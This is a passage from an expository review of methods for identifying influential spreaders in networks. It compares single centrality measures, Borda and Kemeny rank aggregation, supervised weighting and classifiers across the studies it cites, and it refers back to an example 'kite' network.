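Most researchers measure a node's influence by the average size of simulated epidemics that start there. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), one node starts infected. Each infected node passes the infection to each susceptible neighbour with probability $\beta$, then recovers and becomes immune. In the simpler SI model, nodes never recover, so the infection eventually reaches every connected node, and starting nodes differ only in how fast the infection spreads from them. In a typical test, *Identifying Influential Nodes in Complex Networks* runs 100 SI simulations from each node at each of several infection probabilities.

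Bi and colleagues point out that when $\beta$ is very small, the infection rarely gets past the seed's neighbours, so degree is the best predictor. When $\beta$ is very large, the infection reaches much of the network wherever it starts. They therefore test values of $\beta$ near the epidemic threshold, where outbreaks begin to grow large. They estimate this threshold as $\langle k\rangle/(\langle k^2\rangle - \langle k\rangle)$, where $\langle k\rangle$ is the average degree and $\langle k^2\rangle$ the average squared degree. For the kite this gives about 0.32.

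Researchers can use records of real behavior, such as whose posts other people shared, instead of simulations. They can also measure damage by removing nodes and checking how large a connected group remains.

The usual score is the recognition rate. If $I_f$ is the true top fraction $f$ of nodes and $C_f$ is the top fraction according to some ranking, then

$$r(f) = \frac{|I_f \cap C_f|}{|I_f|}.$$

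A random choice scores $f$ on average. The precision function instead divides the average influence of the chosen nodes by that of the true top nodes, so replacing a top node with one of nearly equal influence barely changes the score.

The table applies both kinds of test to the kite. In the seed test, $\beta$ is small enough that degree determines the order. In the removal test, the best choice makes the largest remaining group as small as possible.

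| Task | Best choice | Degree | Betweenness | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the top seed | Diane | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Find the top three seeds | Diane, Fernando, Garth | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Remove one person | Heather | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Remove two people | Fernando, Garth | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Removing Heather leaves a group of seven, and removing anyone in the cluster as well leaves a group of six. Removing Fernando and Garth instead leaves groups of five and three. Borda gets the shortlist right for both tasks but picks the wrong single winner each time, because Fernando and Garth are good at both tasks without being the best at either.

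### Choosing measures before combining them

Madotto and Liu (2016), in *Super-Spreader Identification Using Meta-Centrality*, tested Borda on 16 real networks with weighted links and 297 to 25,241 nodes, including coauthorship networks, online communities and British transport. The eight measures were degree, strength (the sum of a node's link weights), closeness, eigenvector centrality, PageRank, the k-shell number, a weighted version of the k-shell number, and expected force, which was designed specifically to predict spreading.

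Madotto and Liu don't combine all eight. They reason that measures that agree closely support each other, and that measures that hardly agree may add something new, but that measures in between are unreliable. Centrality Zoo's *Meta-centrality* sets out the selection in formulas:

1. For each measure $i$, form one group from $i$ and the measures whose rank correlation with it is at least 0.8. Form another from $i$ and those whose correlation is at most 0.3, and a third by merging the two.
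2. Give each group $x$ the entropy score $E(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{j \in x} p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the correlation between $i$ and $j$ divided by the sum of these correlations. (The minus sign is the usual one for entropy.)
3. Keep the two groups with the highest scores and calculate a Borda ranking from each.

Dividing by $|x|$ favours small groups. In Madotto and Liu's example, a measure scores 0.460 when grouped with three closely related measures, 0.505 when grouped with one that barely correlates with it, and 0.383 when grouped with all four.

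For the true ranking, they ran 100 SI simulations from each node and averaged the infected share over time, so they were measuring how fast infection spreads. They averaged the recognition rate over the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50 percent of nodes. Compared with the best single measure on each network, the better Borda ranking raised this average by 9 to 18 percent in five networks, 2 to 5 percent in eight and about 1 percent in three. They report that this ranking also came first in tests with the SIR model.

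Each network had two candidate rankings, and Madotto and Liu chose between them by comparing both with the simulation. Someone without a simulation wouldn't know which to use. In some networks the candidate with the second-highest entropy had the lower recognition rate, and picking the wrong candidate could easily erase a gain of 1 percent.

The comparison also puts Borda at a disadvantage because the best single measure varies from network to network, and identifying it requires the simulation too. An analyst who always used closeness, for example, would often do worse than the best of the eight measures. A fairer test would choose one measure and one way of combining measures in advance, then try both on new networks. It should also include a plain Borda ranking of all eight measures. The main article doesn't report one, so we can't tell how much selecting the measures contributes.

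The selection rule seems weakly justified. The entropy formula doesn't take spreading into account, and close agreement between two measures may only mean that they count the same thing. Low correlation doesn't guarantee that a measure is useful either. Eccentricity and collective influence (a measure based on the degrees of nodes a few steps away) correlate weakly with most others, and Bi and colleagues found them among the worst at identifying single spreaders. The rule may have worked here because Madotto and Liu started with eight measures already known to predict spreading fairly well.

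*A graph neural network based on feature network for identifying influential nodes* (2025) uses correlations in nearly the opposite way, to avoid duplicate measures. It links measures whose rank correlation passes a threshold of 0.9, then picks measures with many links, skipping any linked to one already chosen. In a coauthorship network, 11 local measures formed five groups. The chosen measures become inputs to a neural network instead of votes in a Borda count. Removing duplicates seems the safer use of correlations when all votes have equal weight.

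### Learning the weights from retweets

If we know how influential some nodes are, we can give more weight to the measures that rank those nodes accurately. Subbian and Melville did this in *Supervised Rank Aggregation for Predicting Influence in Networks* (2011), using Twitter data from November 2009. They calculated 13 measures from who followed, retweeted and mentioned whom. The follower network had 40 million users and 1.1 billion links. They tried to predict which of 9,625 users would get more than 100 retweets in the following week.

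Their Supervised Kemeny Ranking weights each measure by how well it ranks a training group of users. It then uses KwikSort to sort the users by weighted majority.

The table gives two scores for 320 and 1,920 training users. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a random user who passed the threshold ranks above a random user who didn't. Average precision, calculated here on the top 100 names, is higher when the right users are closer to the top.

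| Method | AUC, 320 | AUC, 1,920 | Precision, 320 | Precision, 1,920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past retweets alone | 89.5 | 90.2 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Borda, equal weights | 91.0 | 91.1 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Borda, learned weights | 91.5 | 91.6 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Kemeny, full rankings, equal weights | 88.5 | 89.4 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Kemeny, full rankings, learned weights | 88.9 | 89.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Kemeny, top 15 percent, equal weights | 92.7 | 92.6 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
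| Kemeny, top 15 percent, learned weights | 93.0 | 93.0 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 46.9 | 93.3 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

Using only the top 15 percent of each ranking raised AUC by about 3 to 4 points and required no training. Adding the learned weights, which give the method its name, raised it by only another 0.1 to 0.6 points.

One reason may be that the weights were so similar. Subbian and Melville weighted each of the 13 measures by its AUC, which ranged from about 61 to 90, so the weakest measure still had about two thirds the weight of the strongest. Random guessing would have an AUC of 50. They also tried subtracting this baseline from each AUC, so that a measure no better than guessing would get no weight, but this gave worse results.

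The gain from shortening the lists is harder to interpret. As printed, the algorithm counts a measure's vote on two users only if both are in that measure's top 15 percent. Many pairs therefore get no votes, and their final order can depend on the users' order before sorting. The article doesn't seem to give that initial order.

Borda beat past retweets on AUC but did very badly on the top 100 names, where past retweets alone nearly matched the best combination. A company that wanted to contact 100 people would have done much better using past retweets than Borda.

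Past retweets had an advantage as a measure because they are almost the same thing as future retweets. Combining measures probably helps more when none of them is so close to the outcome, though it still didn't clearly win in the second test, which had no such measure. In that test, Subbian and Melville used five measures of a paper's place in the citation network to try to identify which 77 of 1,716 physics papers had at least 600 downloads in their first 60 days.

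| Method | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 81.1 | 0.45 |
| Number of citations | 80.4 | 0.54 |
| Borda | 77.5 | 0.24 |
| Supervised Kemeny | 81.7 | 0.50 |

Supervised Kemeny had the highest AUC by a small margin, while counting citations did best at the top of the list. Borda did worse than both single measures on both scores. Subbian and Melville conclude that one should always consider the best single measure alongside the combinations.

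Both tests used real outcomes rather than simulated ones. But retweets and downloads measure attention, and a celebrity may get thousands of retweets from followers whose own followers don't pass the message on.

### What a classifier can do that a ranking can't

*Top influencers can be identified universally by combining classical centralities* (Bucur, 2020) reports the strongest results. The study covers 60 networks, most with between 1,000 and 70,000 nodes, and estimates each node's influence from 10,000 SIR simulations at the epidemic threshold. The seven measures are degree, the sum of the neighbours' degrees, the same sum for nodes two steps away, the k-shell number, closeness, PageRank and eigenvector centrality.

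The sum of the neighbours' degrees was the best single measure, with a recognition rate of 0.804 averaged over all networks and over top fractions from 1 to 20 percent. PageRank had the lowest rate, 0.487. A classifier that used all seven measures reached 0.921.

The classifier is a support-vector machine, which treats each node's centrality values as coordinates and fits a boundary between the top spreaders and the rest. Bucur trained a separate classifier for each network and top fraction, using a random half of the nodes labelled as top spreaders or not, and tested it on the other half.

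The classifiers were scored by F1, which combines the share of top spreaders found with the share of chosen nodes that are top spreaders. These scores can be compared with the rankings' recognition rates. A ranking picks exactly as many nodes as there are true top spreaders, so the two shares are equal and its F1 score is the same as its recognition rate.

The difference between 0.804 and 0.921 shows that the seven measures together contain information about spreading that the best single one lacks. It doesn't show that Borda or Kemeny could extract that information, because the classifier has at least three advantages over them:

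- It has seen the right answers for half the network.
- It uses the centrality values, including the sizes of the gaps.
- It can learn that a high value is a bad sign.

The US power grid illustrates the last advantage. Its highest eigenvector values are in a small hub at the edge of the network, far from the larger region where the best spreaders are. For the top 1 percent of spreaders, the best single measure had a recognition rate of 0.347, and a classifier with two measures raised this to 0.509 by learning to avoid the hub. Borda would have ranked the hub's nodes higher. Separating these advantages would require running Borda on the same 60 networks and also training a classifier on one measure alone, which Bucur doesn't report.

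Bucur explains that pairs of measures work well because the best spreaders usually score high on both a local and a global measure. A local measure, such as the sum of the neighbours' degrees, can favour nodes in dense groups at the edge of the network, while a global one, such as closeness or eigenvector centrality, favours nodes near the centre. In one school friendship network, adding closeness to the local measure raised the score from 0.469 to 0.598. This suggests using one local and one global measure when building a combined ranking, instead of as many measures as possible.

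The full classifier's practical gain is smaller than its gain in recognition rate. The best single measure scored 0.962 on the precision function, meaning the nodes it chose spread the infection on average only about 4 percent less widely than the true top nodes. The full classifier scored 0.995.

The classifier also has to be trained on nodes whose true influence is known. In three large networks, Bucur found that it needed between 1 and about 10 percent of the nodes, and *CSBA-Net* (2026) describes a method that trained on just 0.5 percent. But if an analyst knows the process well enough to simulate it from 10 percent of the nodes, simulating it from all of them takes only ten times as long and makes the prediction unnecessary. Classifiers make more sense for huge networks, or when someone has observed real outcomes for some of the nodes and wants to predict the rest.

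### Layers with opposite goals

Rank aggregation can also help when the inputs represent different goals. In *Consensus ranking for multi-objective interventions in multiplex networks*, Pósfai and colleagues (2019) consider networks with several layers, each with the same nodes but different links. They want to remove nodes so that some layers break into pieces while others stay connected.

The ideal node to remove has many links in the layers to destroy and few in the layers to preserve. To find such nodes, one method ranks the nodes in each layer by degree, but reverses the ranking in the layers to preserve so that nodes with few links come first. It then combines all the rankings with Borda or Kemeny and removes nodes from the top of the combined ranking.

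One example is a group of 100 captive rhesus macaques. Caretakers sometimes remove unusually aggressive animals to reduce fighting, but want the group to stay together. The network's layers record conflict, signals of submission, grooming and huddling. The other examples are 575 US airports, with a layer for each of five airlines, and 61 members of a university department, with five kinds of social ties.

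How well this works depends on how similar the layers are. An airport with many flights on one airline tends to have many on the others, so breaking up two airlines' networks while preserving the other three was nearly impossible. Among the macaques, an animal's rank in the conflict and submission layers was almost unrelated to its rank in grooming and huddling, so breaking up some layers hardly interfered with preserving the others.

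The macaque result comes from removing 55 percent of the animals, though, which is far more than a caretaker would remove to stop a few fights. In simulated networks, Pósfai and colleagues found that the two goals conflict most when only a few nodes are removed, so the method might work less well if a caretaker removed only a few animals.

They also found that on the real networks, without reversed layers, Kemeny's average distance to the input rankings was only marginally smaller than Borda's, except in the airline network. They computed the Kemeny ranking with a local search that starts from the Borda ranking, so the true minimum could be lower. Ties may explain the airline exception. Many airports probably have no flights on a given airline and so share last place in that layer, and this Borda count gives tied nodes the worst position.

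Kemeny's smaller distance to the input rankings didn't make its targets better overall. When Pósfai and colleagues simulated networks with four layers, Borda was better at breaking up the layers they wanted to destroy, and Kemeny was better at preserving the others. They continued with Borda because it is faster. They gave weight $w$ to the layers to destroy and $1-w$ to the layers to preserve, and varied $w$ to trace the possible compromises. This is a good use of weights, because the analyst can set them by how much each goal matters and doesn't have to estimate them.

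Ranking each layer separately ignores links between layers. In *InterConRank*, Ren and Jiang (2026) study networks with such links, for example between researchers and papers. Their method updates the scores in all layers together, so scores in one layer can affect those in another, and returns a separate ranking for each layer. On four scholarly networks, its ranking of researchers in the collaboration layer had the highest correlations with total citations and with the h-index, the largest number $h$ such that a researcher has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. Where one layer affects another, modelling the effect directly seems better than combining separate rankings afterwards.

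### Influential in which process?

All these tests assume that the analyst has chosen the right kind of influence. Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues reported in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks* (2010) that the best single spreaders are in the network's core, as measured by k-shell number, and aren't necessarily the nodes with the highest degree or betweenness. That finding depends on the network. One of the 60 networks in Bucur's larger collection, a file-sharing network, has only one k-shell, so choosing nodes by k-shell number is the same as choosing them at random. A result from 16 networks could similarly fail to generalize.

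Researchers disagree about how much the infection probability matters, but their findings are compatible. *Identify influential spreaders in complex networks, the role of neighborhood* (2015) maintains that the infection probability has little effect on the order of the nodes unless it is large. *Spreaders in the Network SIR Model* (2012) finds that the relative performance of centrality measures often depends on it, although eigenvector centrality was usually best regardless. Both can be right because a small change in the true order of the nodes can change which of several similarly accurate measures predicts it best.

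When the spreading process is known, combining rankings may add little to a measure designed for that process. *Leveraging percolation theory to single out influential spreaders in networks* (2016) tests one such measure, non-backtracking centrality, which resembles eigenvector centrality but doesn't let a node's score return to it directly from a neighbour. On random networks with few short loops, at the epidemic threshold, outbreaks from the measure's top-ranked nodes were as large as those from the true best spreaders. This result may not hold for real networks, which usually have many short loops.

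Real spreading can also differ from any of these models. *Spreading dynamics in complex networks* (Pei and Makse, 2013) examined how information spread on the blogging site LiveJournal and found that only a small fraction of users took part. A simulation in which every node passes information on with the same probability will overrate well-connected people who never share anything. So will every measure based only on the links, and combining such measures can't correct this.

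### From the best node to the best group

Analysts often want to choose several nodes, and the best group may not be made up of the best individual nodes. In the kite network, Heather is the best single person to remove, but the best pair is Fernando and Garth. No ranking can put both choices at the top, because its top two nodes must include its top one.

*Ranking influential spreaders is an ill-defined problem* (Gu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is common. Gu and colleagues searched every possible group of nodes in small networks for the one whose removal shrinks the largest connected component most. In a real network of 40 people linked by sexual contact, up to half of the best group of one size was missing from the best group of the next size. The best pair to vaccinate can also depend on the infection probability. In one ten-node network, when infection was certain, the best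 pair was the one whose removal split the network most, but when infection was unlikely, it was the pair with the most links. Gu and colleagues accept that choosing the top-ranked nodes is probably close to optimal in networks with a few very well-connected nodes.

Choosing several seeds for a spread raises a similar difficulty, because two seeds in the same cluster reach many of the same people. Kitsak and colleagues found that the distance between seeds becomes crucial when there are several. In Bi and colleagues' tests, the measures that best identified single spreaders tended to rank nodes that were close together at the top, while the best measures for groups of 50 seeds, such as leverage centrality, selected nodes spread across the network.

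The top 50 nodes of a Borda ranking could be good seeds individually but a poor group. This is a particular concern for combined rankings because measures that agree often favour the same dense core. One remedy is to choose the first node, remove it from the network, recalculate the measures and combine them again before choosing the next.

*Systematic comparison between methods for the detection of influential spreaders* (Erkol, Castellano and Radicchi, 2019) compared many ways of choosing groups of seeds on 100 real networks. The baseline was a greedy algorithm that takes the spreading process into account but is too slow for large networks. Simple measures, such as closeness or a version of degree that adapts as nodes are chosen, performed almost as well. Hybrids of two or more measures improved performance by a further 2 to 5 percent.
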